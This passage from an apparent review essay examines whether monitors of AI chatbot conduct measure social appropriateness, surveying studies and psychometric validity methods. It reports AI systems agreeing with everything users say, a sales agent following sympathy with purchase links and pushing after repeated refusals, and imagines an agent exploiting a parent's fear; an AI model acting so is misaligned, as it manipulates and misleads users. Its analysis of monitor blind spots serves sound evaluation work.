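Recipients may value an acknowledgment at first but tire of it with repetition. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) had 82 young Korean adults exchange personal disclosures with GPT-4o in a text chatroom. Participants answered 33 questions, from shallow to deep, in three stages of about 15 minutes each, and the model answered the same questions about its assigned persona. Participants rated how close they felt to their partner after each stage and were interviewed at the end.

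The first 29 participants talked to the model with no special instructions about empathy. Individual replies contained the usual signs of empathy, such as validation and reflection, but participants noticed over time that they got the same validation whatever they said, which supports the third premise. One described "an AI that simply agrees with everything I say". Participants still felt closer to the model after every stage, so some kind of relationship formed despite the hollow sympathy.

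Hong and colleagues also used word lists to count features of the replies. Formulaic transitions, such as "Shall we move on to the next question?", correlated negatively with closeness (−0.39). But closeness rose throughout the session, so any feature that became less common over that time would tend to correlate negatively with it.

For another 53 participants, the model criticized and rewrote each draft before sending it, with instructions to sound more natural and to offer empathy only when the user's concern fitted its persona. The average count of colloquial markers rose from 0.24 to 1.09, but agreement markers also rose, from 0.12 to 0.20. Participants felt closer to this version after the first stage (an average of 2.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.26), but by the third stage the difference was no longer significant. Among participants whose partner had a persona like their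 own, 10 of 16 found the model too positive, encouraging or agreeable (one called it "almost too inhumanly positive"), compared with 1 of 13 in the earlier group.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and the rewriting instructions changed several things at once, so they cannot say which change caused the complaints. But a monitor that scored only naturalness, or that sampled only the first 15 minutes, would have recorded an improvement. Scores from an established program for rating empathy in single replies also did not distinguish 20 participants who reported hollow or excessive empathy from nine who did not, although with so few people only a large difference would have shown up.

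### The missing direct test

The cost argument predicts that polite phrases will correlate more weakly with ratings of a chatbot's conduct than with ratings of a person's. To test this, a researcher would have to count cues in an AI system's replies and ask people to rate how socially appropriate those replies are. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did this. One may exist, but direct evidence seems scarce.

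*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) comes close to testing whether surface cues measure social appropriateness. It compared measurable features of AI responses with the qualities people perceived in those responses, while holding other features constant. Some features were proxies for a particular quality, while others, such as length, were not meant to measure any of the qualities.

| Feature of the response | Quality people perceived | Association (β) |
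|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Coherence | 0.09 |
| Viewpoint markers | Diversity of viewpoints | 0.08 |
| Density of information | Factuality | 0.01 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | 0.01 |
| Caution markers | Safety | −0.01 |
| Length | Factual and informative | 0.09 |
| Lists and headings | Helpfulness | 0.07 |
| Refusal language | Helpfulness | −0.05 |

All of these associations are small. Length predicted perceived factuality as well as the best proxy predicted the quality it was meant to measure, and caution markers were almost unrelated to perceived safety. A developer who picks cues by what they seem to measure could easily pick the wrong ones. None of the qualities was social appropriateness, though, and a phrase of condolence may affect a grieving user more than a heading affects someone who asked for a recipe.

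Experiments that vary a chatbot's language can show whether a cue itself affects people. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) gave each participant one of eight versions of a chatbot whose language varied in attitude, authority and reasoning. Authority and reasoning had no effect of their own on trust, and none of the three detectably changed participants' situational empathy. A monitor that counted authoritative phrasing would have recorded clear differences between some of the versions, but its counts would not have shown much about how users responded.

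Researchers have done more work on whether AI systems seem human than on whether they behave in socially appropriate ways. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often four systems showed 13 human-like behaviors in conversations with a simulated user. Three LLM judges labeled 12 of the behaviors, and a program counted first-person pronouns, the 13th. To check the measures against human perception, the researchers had 1,101 people talk to either a highly or a minimally human-like system. This is the right kind of check, but it tested whether the measures track human-likeness, not social appropriateness.

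Different cue measures can also rank the same models differently. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) asked four models to say who was wrong in 690 invented social conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash used first-person pronouns in 84 percent of its replies and GPT-4.1 Mini in 12 percent, so Gemini would seem much more human-like by that count. But GPT-4.1 Mini scored highest, and Gemini lowest, on automated measures of human-like style, warmth and closeness. The study collected no ratings from users, so it cannot show which measure, if either, matches their impressions. Ayad and Mitra acknowledge that they assume patterns from human conversation carry over to AI.

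One benchmark, *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), scores appropriateness by name. It tests how voice models respond to Chinese speech, including cues that are audible but not in the words. If someone who sounds like a child says "I forgot my keys and can't get into the house", a good reply might be to call a parent and stay put, while an adult might want a locksmith. An LLM judge scores the text of such replies from 0 to 5, using rubrics that people checked.

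The models often failed to adapt even when they could recognize the cue. The researchers use the term "Caption Trap" for cases where a model describes what it heard instead of responding to the person. A monitor that counted references to the user's voice or mood would score this highly. Describing a cue and responding to it can be hard to tell apart. One of the benchmark's own sample answers tells a coughing user, "I hear you coughing a bit", before suggesting water and rest. Some people who had asked only for the longest river in South America would find that considerate, and others would find it intrusive. The benchmark offers its sample answers as acceptable adaptations, not as rules for every conversation.

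### Rhythm and timing in voice systems

Appropriate speech rhythm and turn timing are harder for a voice system to produce than the word "sorry". The system has to maintain them continuously, and developers may not have trained it to get every detail right. Differences in rhythm and timing could therefore still help measure social appropriateness when differences in polite wording do not.

*Distributional Metrics for Evaluating Spoken Conversational Systems* (Bokkahalli Satish, Cooper and colleagues, September 2026) introduced the Conversational Distribution Score (CDS), which compares how a feature varies across a system's conversations with how it varies across human ones. The score uses the whole distribution because two systems can have the same average pause even if one always waits half a second and the other alternates between interrupting and falling silent.

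The first step is to measure the distance between two distributions, T for the system under test and R for the human reference:

d(T, R) = √( ∫₀¹ [F_T⁻¹(u) − F_R⁻¹(u)]² du )

Here F⁻¹(u) is the value below which a share u of the measurements falls, so F⁻¹(0.5) is the median. The formula lines up the two sets of measurements percentile by percentile, squares the gap at each one, averages the squares and takes the square root. The second step brings in a "distractor" distribution, A, which represents less successful or less natural conversation:

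CDS = 100 × d(T, A) / [d(T, R) + d(T, A)]

A score of 100 means the system matches the human reference, 0 means it matches the distractor, and 50 means it is equally far from both. Suppose every percentile of syllable length is 40 milliseconds higher for the system than for the reference, and 60 milliseconds higher for the distractor than for the system. The score is 100 × 60/(40 + 60) = 60. If the system's percentiles were 40 milliseconds lower than the reference's, the system would be just as far from the reference but 140 milliseconds from the distractor, and would score 78. The score therefore depends on the size and direction of the error and on the choice of distractor.

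The composite score combines eight features, averaged within each of three families and then across the families:

| Family | Features |
|---|---|
| Pace | Speech sounds per second; syllable-like units per second; duration of those units |
| Rhythm | How much neighboring units differ in duration; how long the last unit in a stretch of speech is compared with the typical earlier one |
| Turn interaction | Length of turns; gap before a reply, which is negative when speakers overlap; each speaker's share of the talking time |

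A separate semantic baseline uses two features of the words: whether a reply follows logically from the previous turns and how predictable it is to GPT-2, an older language model.

The human reference came from 88 conversations that the participants had rated as highly successful. For the distractor, the team used either 35 human conversations of medium success or 120 synthetic dialogues between AI speakers. They then scored conversations in which 56 callers did tasks such as rescheduling a flight with voice systems from Google, OpenAI, Inworld and xAI. Other listeners compared 295 pairs of these conversations for humanness, casting 1,026 votes in total.

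The table shows how well the scores matched the votes. The Spearman correlations, which use the order of the values instead of their size, compare the difference in score between two conversations with the share of votes each received. The figures in parentheses show how many of the six pairs of systems the score put in the same order as the listeners did.

| Measure | Medium-success human distractor | Synthetic distractor |
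|---|---|---|
| Composite of eight features | 0.22 (5 of 6) | 0.27 (3 of 6) |
| Duration of syllable-like units | 0.50 (4 of 6) | 0.62 (5 of 6) |
| Semantic baseline | 0.08 (4 of 6) | −0.24 (1 of 6) |

A single timed cue predicted which conversation listeners preferred much better than the composite did. Adding cues to a score can therefore weaken it if they have little to do with what the score is meant to predict. The result for syllable duration held up well when the team resampled callers, with 95 percent ranges of 0.41 to 0.59 and 0.54 to 0.68, but it covers only four systems. If one system had both odd syllable lengths and an artificial timbre, listeners might have voted against it because of the timbre. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues do not claim that correcting the durations alone would make a system sound more human.

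The rankings are weaker evidence than they seem from agreement on five of six pairs. Of the 24 possible orders of four systems, four agree with the listeners on at least five pairs, so a random order would do as well one time in six. With the synthetic distractor, the composite ordered three pairs correctly, which is the average for a random order.

The team also tested how much speech the score needs. The whole conversations lasted about 2 to 13 minutes. When the team pooled all of a system's turns from these conversations before scoring, 30 callers were enough to recover at least five of the six comparisons in 99 percent of random samples. When they scored each conversation first, they needed 40 callers to reach 95 percent. With only the first 30 seconds or the first minute of each conversation, neither method succeeded even with all 56 callers.

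This test checked whether the excerpts reproduced the score's own ranking from the full recordings, not the listeners' ranking. The excerpts also all came from the start, where slices of gaze and smiles represented human conversations poorly too. A minute from the middle might do better, but until someone tests that, a company has no good reason to rank voice systems by how their calls begin.

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had listeners judge humanness, which can be very different from appropriateness. They collected 2,968 judgments of short spoken dialogues from 397 people. Listeners took human speakers for human in 87 percent of the English trials and 70 percent of the Chinese ones, but took the nine AI systems, all from 2025 or earlier, for human in only 7 to 31 percent. Ratings on 18 dimensions put the systems near human level for logical coherence and memory,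 but lower for rhythm, stress and emotional expression. The systems also rarely produced breath sounds or fillers such as "um". A widow who calls the bank about her husband's account may want patience and a correct answer, and has no obvious need for these sounds.

### Word counts and ratings of 25 models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, mainly asked whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior. To find out, Contreras collected 2,500 replies from 25 models to 20 everyday prompts. Three LLM judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300, on five qualities. A program also measured features of the text. This makes it possible to compare counted cues with human ratings of AI behavior, with each model's average as one data point:

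| Text measure | Rated quality | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Disclaimers | Verbosity | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Offers of further help | Verbosity | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Formatting, such as headings and lists | Responsiveness | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Exclamation marks per 100 words | Responsiveness | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Refusal phrases | Guardedness | −0.42 | 0.05 |

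Counts best predicted qualities that are themselves close to counts, such as verbosity, which depends partly on how many words a model writes. Neither exclamation marks nor formatting predicted responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user and is closer to good conduct. With only 25 models, the analysis could have missed a moderate relation. The 95 percent interval for exclamation marks runs from −0.26 to 0.36.

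The result for refusal phrases is the most useful warning about surface cues. People found the models that used more of these phrases less guarded, although the list was meant to measure caution. Perhaps phrases such as "I can't" also appear in frank or sympathetic replies, or perhaps cautious models deflect requests without refusing them. Contreras had decided to check every text measure against human ratings before interpreting it, and so discarded this one. Without that check, the list would have seemed an obvious measure of caution.

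Word count has a correlation of 0.87 with the LLM judges' verbosity ratings and 0.44 with people's, but part of that gap comes from noise in the human averages, which had a reliability of only 0.31 for verbosity. Dividing 0.44 by √0.31 gives about 0.79, so word count may track people's shared view of verbosity nearly as well as it tracks the judges'. The same correction gives only about 0.09 for exclamation marks, because there was almost no relation to begin with.

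Asking the models how they behave, instead of counting cues, was a poor way to predict human ratings. The models' self-descriptions correlated with those ratings at only 0.09 on average. For responsiveness, self-descriptions agreed much better with the LLM judges (0.53) than with people (0.18), although this difference rests on one test that only just reached significance. If the difference is real, a developer who validated a monitor only against LLM judges could overestimate how well it agrees with people.

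### Quality scores and completed sales

Companies often want a monitor to predict something other than a rating, such as whether the customer buys. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, studied a Chinese matchmaking platform where parents seek partners for their adult children. The platform's human agents and an AI agent sell subscriptions by chat. An LLM judge scored conversations from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, including empathy, memory for what the customer had said, and pacing (judging when to press on and when to wait). The study used rubric scores rather than counts, but it tested the same assumption, that a better score means a better result.

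A pilot with 14 conversations could not separate the effect of quality on sales from the difference between human and AI agents, or from the way the researchers selected the conversations. The three conversations that led to a sale had a lower average quality score (2.48) than the 11 that did not (2.70). All three were handled by human agents, and none of the ten AI conversations led to a sale. The researchers had also drawn the human conversations from completed transactions, but had chosen the AI conversations because the users were highly engaged.

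They next scored 60 conversations by human agents only, 25 of which had led to a verified payment. This time, higher scores went with sales:

| Score | Correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Memory for the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted total of all seven dimensions | 0.27 |

Only the first two of the seven dimensions remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The total did worse than either, much as the composite speech score did worse than syllable duration. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the total's lower correlation could be due to chance, but it could be, because with 60 conversations the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.35 runs from about 0.11 to 0.55. Giving pacing more weight and memory none, as the pilot had suggested, raised the total's correlation to 0.35.

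Pacing still predicted sales when the analysis controlled for conversation length, with an odds ratio of 3.18 for each extra point. Only about 0.5 percent of the platform's conversations led to a sale, so if the ratio held across the platform, one more point for pacing would go with a rise to about 1.6 percent. The judge may also have given higher marks for pacing because the transcript showed that the customer was about to buy.

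Removing the AI conversations fixed the confound, but the positive results now describe only human sellers. It is still unknown whether the same scores predict an AI agent's sales. The researchers' observations of the AI agent fit the cost argument well. In seven of ten conversations they examined, the agent expressed empathy and immediately followed with a link to buy. In six, the agent kept pushing while the user turned down the pitch at least three times. Counting sympathetic phrases would have raised the agent's score for the first habit without detecting the second.

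Sales are a poor measure of appropriateness. An agent who exploited a mother's fear that her son would die alone might sell more one-year plans than one who told her honestly that she could wait. A monitor trained only on sales could then rate the first agent higher.

### OpenAI's classifiers for emotional cues

The largest of these efforts to measure social cues in AI conversations comes from OpenAI. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes 25 classifiers and their use on more than three million conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents the work as a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab.

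Each classifier is a question to an LLM, which answers yes, no or unsure. Five top-level classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence on the chatbot. Of the twenty classifiers for more specific cues, twelve cover the user's messages, six cover the assistant's, and two cover an exchange between them. The assistant's cues include claiming to be sentient, making demands on the user, and using a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie". A word list could find many of the pet names, but the LLM also receives the earlier messages as context.

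To save computation, the system runs a specific classifier only if a related top-level classifier returns a yes. Otherwise it records a no. This makes sense for a study of emotional use, but it could hide misconduct. If a landlord's chatbot called a tenant "sweetheart" in a dispute about a bill, the top-level classifiers might detect no loneliness or dependence, and the system would never check for a pet name. When the check does run, it doesn't measure whether the name was welcome, so it would return a yes both for a user who had asked a companion app to say "honey" and for a tenant who had not asked for a pet name.

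The team validated each classifier against what they call a "small set" of OpenAI's own conversation examples, but they report no accuracy figures. One of the two other kinds of evidence they offer comes from a survey of about 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode who talked mostly in English. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which the classifiers found cues such as affection and requests for support. This is a reasonable check on the cues in users' messages, because people who regard a chatbot as a friend should write to it differently. It is weaker evidence about the assistant's conduct, because nobody asked the users whether a particular reply was appropriate.

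The other evidence comes from a randomized trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers instructed one voice version to express its feelings openly and another to stay formal and restrain its emotions. The classifiers for the assistant's messages flagged the expressive voice more often, as working classifiers should. Users of the expressive voice did not clearly show more emotional cues themselves. The text version, which had neither instruction, was flagged more often than the expressive voice, so the scores do not simply reflect how emotional the developers meant each version to be.

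Phang and colleagues also identify a bias toward long conversations. In the trial, one positive message was enough to mark a whole conversation as positive, so a long conversation had more chances of a false alarm. They propose an adjusted score for a conversation with N classified messages, of which m are positive:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and K is the length of a standard conversation. The adjusted score is the chance that K randomly chosen messages include at least one positive. With one positive among 50 messages and a K of 10, the score falls from 1 to 0.2. The adjustment left the overall pattern across light and heavy users much the same. It would be risky for monitoring conduct, because it lowers the score for one genuine insult in a long conversation exactly as much as for one false alarm.

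The team reasonably recommends using the classifiers to describe patterns across many users, not to describe single conversations precisely. To protect privacy, no person read the three million conversations, so nobody could compare the classifiers' labels with a human reading of the same text. The trial's participants, however, had agreed to closer analysis of their data. Researchers could ask people to rate a sample of those 31,857 conversations for appropriateness and compare the ratings with the classifiers' labels.

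## Testing whether a monitor measures appropriateness

Comparing a monitor's labels with people's ratings is only the first step in testing its validity, because the ratings may be poor and a monitor can match good ratings for the wrong reason. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and the methods they developed also suit conversation monitors.

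### Validity without a perfect criterion

A construct is a quality, such as anxiety or appropriateness, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that researchers need this kind of evidence whenever they have no criterion they fully trust.

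In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a psychologist treats a patient's habit of counting the dots in a test drawing as a sign of rigidity, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. But the psychiatrist may have rated a patient as rigid partly for straightening a desk blotter, which is not obviously better evidence than counting dots. If the dot-counting and the ratings agree, Cronbach and Meehl conclude only that both reflect some common factor. Similarly, if a monitor agrees with a panel, we can conclude only that both reflect some common factor, which may not be appropriateness.

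Cronbach and Meehl recommend testing many predictions because no single comparison can settle what a test measures. Suppose students who score high on a questionnaire sweat more when they hear they have failed an exam. The questionnaire may measure anxiety or academic ambition. The anxiety interpretation gains support if friends describe the high scorers as tense, patients with anxiety disorders also score high, and the scores have almost no relation to career goals. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of links that a theory proposes between constructs and observations a nomological network.

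Researchers can also test a monitor against the predictions of a theory of appropriateness. If norms depend on the setting, a monitor's score for a joke should fall when the joke moves from a comedy app to a bank's chatbot. Complaints should be more common after conversations with low scores, and the score should not depend on whether the customer typed on a phone or a laptop. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the monitor, the theory or the design of the study.

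A good measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt, and they now trust a thermometer over their own touch. A monitor could in principle correct a careless panel, but it would first need a long record of correct predictions in cases where the panel's were wrong.

### Separating one quality from another

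In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out that a test can also fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. A measure therefore needs discriminant validity (low correlation with measures of different constructs) as well as convergent validity.

To check both, researchers measure several qualities, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table. Two measures of the same quality should correlate clearly, even when they use different methods. That correlation should be higher than any between different qualities measured by different methods, and preferably higher than those between different qualities measured by the same method. The pattern of correlations among the qualities should also be similar whichever method researchers use.

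Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed these requirements. One of their examples comes from a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty and other traits through ratings by their peers and through a word-association test:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Courtesy and honesty, both from peer ratings | 0.74 |
| Courtesy and school drive, both from peer ratings | 0.76 |
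| Courtesy from peer ratings and courtesy from the test | 0.13 |
| Honesty from peer ratings and courtesy from the test | 0.14 |

The test's courtesy score was no more closely related to the peers' ratings of courtesy than to their ratings of honesty. Unreliability explains part of this, since the test's courtesy score had a reliability of only 0.28 and the peer ratings 0.82. But correcting for both raises the correlation between them from 0.13 to only about 0.27. The peers probably formed a general opinion of each child and used it to rate several traits, much as the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study did with overlapping questions about empathy.

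*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes a version of the method that estimates correlations between the underlying qualities instead of between raw scores, because more elaborate statistical models often fail to reach a solution.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick describes two general ways a measure can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. A count of thank-yous has both faults as a measure of appropriateness. It leaves out whether the speaker answered the question, and it varies with how well the software recognizes the speaker's accent.

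Messick treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted and used, so the same count might be valid evidence of how often staff thank customers but not of how well they treat them. Researchers should also look at what happens when people act on the scores. If employees with a certain accent lose shifts because the software mishears them, the measure is flawed. If an employee loses shifts because of an accurate score, the employer's policy may still be harsh, but better measurement would not change that.

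### Construct validity in AI evaluation

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these ideas to computer systems and describes seven aspects of construct validity, from whether scores look plausible to what happens when people use them. One example is a model that US healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The model was meant to identify the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted future costs. Black patients with poor access to care had cost less than white patients with similar needs, and only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black.

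A developer could have compared that model with another model that also predicted costs, found that they agreed closely, and called the first model validated. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Similarly, an LLM judge that rewards apologies will tend to agree with a program that counts them, whether or not the apologies were appropriate.

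AI researchers often leave out such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 mostly recent language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Researchers defined what they meant to measure in 78 percent of them, but nearly half of the definitions were of disputed concepts, such as "harmlessness". They offered evidence of construct validity for 53 percent of the benchmarks, and used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models in 16 percent. The 53 percent is generous, since it includes benchmarks whose designers simply argued that their design captured what users wanted.

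Reviewers sometimes classified the same benchmark differently. Their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, so the percentages are approximate. But the gap between the number of benchmarks with a definition and the number with statistical tests is too large for this disagreement to explain. More recently, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) assessed the convergent and discriminant validity of 56 AI benchmarks.

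Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Defining the construct and choosing conversations

Suppose the bank wants to validate a monitor for its chatbot. Once it has chosen its judges and described the chatbot's role, it should write down what "appropriate" doesn't cover, such as factual accuracy. Bean and colleagues also recommend measuring each component separately. The bank might distinguish acknowledging a customer's situation from respecting the customer's privacy, because a chatbot could do one well and the other badly. The bank should record its predictions before anyone sees the scores, so that nobody can explain away a failed prediction.

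The conversations also have to contain enough information. *Measure only what is measurable* (van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers routinely try to predict users' opinions from transcripts without asking whether this is possible. A customer who taps three buttons to check a bank balance leaves almost no sign of how the exchange felt. The paper proposes minimum requirements for a conversation, which might cover its length and whether the user could write freely. If a conversation doesn't meet them, the bank should send the customer a questionnaire instead.

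A random sample shows how the monitor performs in ordinary use, but it contains few serious lapses. If 1 percent of conversations contain one, a random sample of 500 will include about five, too few to show what share the monitor catches. The bank therefore needs a second sample with many difficult cases, such as deaths, fraud and repeated wrong answers. These cases should not come only from the monitor's own flags, because that would exclude every lapse the monitor missed. The bank should also include some conversations that the developers never use to adjust the monitor, because they could overfit it to the ones they do use.

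### Collecting ratings and estimating their reliability

The raters should not know the monitor's scores. One group should rate appropriateness and another should rate warmth, just as separate coders should count acts and give global ratings. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that evaluations of dialogue systems typically ask only one question per construct, so the result depends on how that question is worded. The bank could ask "How well did the chatbot's conduct suit the situation?" and "Would you want the bank to treat a relative this way?", then check whether the answers agree.

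Next, the bank estimates how reliable the panel's average ratings are. If the monitor correlates with them at 0.45 and their reliability is 0.60, the standard correction gives

0.45 / √0.60 = 0.58

This is the estimated correlation with the average ratings of an unlimited number of similar raters. If the panel has five members, increasing it to ten would raise the reliability to 0.75, by the Spearman–Brown formula. The bank could then expect to observe a correlation of about 0.50 without changing the monitor.

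The corrected figure depends heavily on the reliability estimate. It would be 0.71 if the true reliability were 0.40, and 0.50 if it were 0.80. The correction removes only random disagreement, not a bias the whole panel shares. The bank should report the uncorrected 0.45 as well, because that is what anyone comparing the monitor with the actual ratings will find.

The monitor needs its own reliability check. Unlike a word count, an LLM judge may give the same transcript different scores on different runs. The bank can score each conversation several times, and again with a reworded judging prompt, to measure how much the scores vary for the same conduct.

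### Appropriateness or warmth

Suppose the monitor's scores correlate at 0.45 with the panel's appropriateness ratings but at 0.60 with the panel's warmth ratings. The monitor is then better interpreted as a measure of warmth, even if its developers named it "appropriateness score".

Whether the monitor measures anything about appropriateness beyond warmth depends on how closely people's ratings of the two correlate. The monitor's correlation with warmth is 0.60. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.75, a monitor that measured only warmth would be expected to correlate with appropriateness at 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. The bank observed exactly that correlation, so in this case the monitor adds no information about appropriateness beyond warmth. If the ratings correlate at 0.60 instead, warmth accounts for a correlation of 0.36. The monitor then adds a little information, and its correlation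 with appropriateness is 0.14 after controlling for warmth.

Before concluding that the monitor measures warmth, the bank should check that the two sets of ratings are about equally reliable, since warmth may be easier to rate. If the warmth ratings had a reliability of 0.90 and the appropriateness ratings only 0.50, the corrected correlations would be 0.63 and 0.64, and there would be no reason to call the monitor a warmth measure. With the reliability of 0.60 from the earlier example, the corrected correlation with appropriateness is 0.58, still lower than the uncorrected correlation of 0.60 with warmth. A gap between 0.45 and 0.60 could easily be due to chance with 50 conversations, but that would be unlikely with 200.

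A company could still use the monitor to measure warmth, but the monitor might give the bank's chatbot a high score for praising a customer's reckless transfer.

### Added value over length and sentiment

Another possibility is that the monitor mostly measures the length of the chatbot's replies and their sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the words are. To test this, the bank can fit one formula that predicts the panel's ratings from word count and sentiment, and a second that also includes the monitor's score. It can then measure how much better the second formula predicts ratings for conversations that it did not use to fit either one.

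Suppose that predictions based on length and sentiment have a correlation of 0.40 with the ratings, and that adding the monitor raises this to 0.47. The share of variation explained then rises from 16 to 22 percent. The monitor alone, with a correlation of 0.45, explains 20 percent, but it adds only 6 percentage points to what length and sentiment explain, so most of what it predicts was already available from them. A customer could not tell this if the vendor reported only the 0.45.

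Cronbach and Meehl suggest a way to set a lower bound on the contamination. If creativity has nothing to do with knowledge and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. By the same reasoning, if length has nothing to do with appropriateness and a monitor's score correlates at 0.50 with word count, then at least 25 percent of the reliable variation in the score is irrelevant to appropriateness.

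But length sometimes matters. The man with stinging eyes needed a short answer, and a longer one would have been less appropriate. Messick acknowledges that deciding what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas, for instance, contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of broader mathematical ability. The bank therefore needs either a justification for treating length as irrelevant or a claim limited to conversations where it is.

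### Groups and languages

A monitor can be valid on average but unfair to particular users, like the toxicity classifiers that penalized African American English. Comparing correlations between groups can miss this. Suppose the monitor correlates at 0.5 with panel ratings for both English and Spanish conversations, and the panels rate both sets 5 out of 7 on average. If the monitor's average score is 5.0 in English and 4.2 in Spanish, a single cutoff will flag many more Spanish conversations, even though the monitor ranks conversations equally well in both languages.

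Comparing conversations that people rate the same is more useful. In the healthcare example, Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, which revealed that cost was a faulty proxy for health. The bank can likewise check whether the monitor gives similar scores in both languages to conversations the panel rated 5. However, Spanish-speaking raters may use the seven-point scale differently from English-speaking raters. Having some bilingual people rate conversations in both languages would help show whether a difference in scores comes from a more generous panel or a biased monitor.

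### Edited pairs

So far, the bank has only observed how scores vary together. It can learn more by changing something and measuring the effect. Messick thinks studies of how scores respond to experimental changes are probably more illuminating than studies of correlations. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of coaching pupils for an intelligence test. If their schoolwork improves along with their scores, the test may well be valid, but if only the scores rise, it is a poor measure of how well they think.

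For a monitor, the bank can write two versions of the same exchange. In some pairs the surface cues change and the conduct stays the same, while in others the conduct changes and the cues stay the same:

| What changes | First version | Second version | Expected effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite phrase | "Your new card should arrive on Friday." | "Thank you! Your new card should arrive on Friday." | Little or none |
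| Length | "The fee is $25." | "The fee that applies to this service is $25." | Little or none |
| Conduct in the reply | "I'm sorry for your loss. Please take all the time you need. Thank you." | "I'm sorry for your loss. Please stop asking about the money. Thank you." | A large fall |
| The customer's news | A customer reports a wedding and the chatbot replies, "Congratulations, and thank you for telling us!" | A customer reports a death and the chatbot gives the same reply. | A large fall |

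A monitor that processes only the chatbot's replies cannot pass the last test, because it receives identical text both times.

A panel of people also has to rate the pairs, because the bank's assumptions about what an edit does might be wrong. An added "thank you" can make a reply slightly more courteous, so a small rise in the score may be correct. Suppose that adding polite phrases to 100 replies raises the panel's average score by 0.1 points and the monitor's by 0.8. Suppose also that making 100 replies dismissive lowers the panel's average by 2.5 points and the monitor's by 0.3. The monitor then responds more to polite phrases than to dismissiveness, even if its scores correlate strongly with the panel's across ordinary conversations.

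Edited pairs may read unnaturally, and a monitor that passes them can still miss a kind of lapse that nobody thought to include. The pairs work best alongside a sample of real conversations.

### When violations are rare

If the bank wants to flag violations, it also has to choose a cutoff and count the mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of violations that a monitor flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it leaves alone. Suppose that sensitivity is 90 percent, specificity is 95 percent, and 1 percent of conversations contain a violation. In 10,000 conversations:

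| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15 percent, are correct. Acceptable conversations are so much more common than violations that wrongly flagging 5 percent of them produces more flags than catching 90 percent of the violations. For half of its flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.1 percent.

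Whether 15 percent is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A reviewer who read 585 random conversations would find about six violations, while reading the same number of flagged conversations would turn up about 15 times as many. But a company that automatically penalized a developer or an employee for each flag would be wrong about 85 percent of the time.

A validation sample with a high share of violations can hide this problem. If half the conversations in the sample contained a violation, about 95 percent of the same monitor's flags would be correct. A bank that tested the monitor on its set of difficult cases would therefore need to recalculate this figure for ordinary traffic.

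The flags also exaggerate how common violations are, at 5.9 percent instead of 1 percent. The bank can correct for this:

estimated rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01, the true rate. But if the bank wrongly believed that specificity was 96 percent instead of 95, it would estimate 2.2 percent, more than double the true rate. Estimating the rate of a rare event therefore requires a very precise figure for specificity, which requires a large sample of acceptable conversations.

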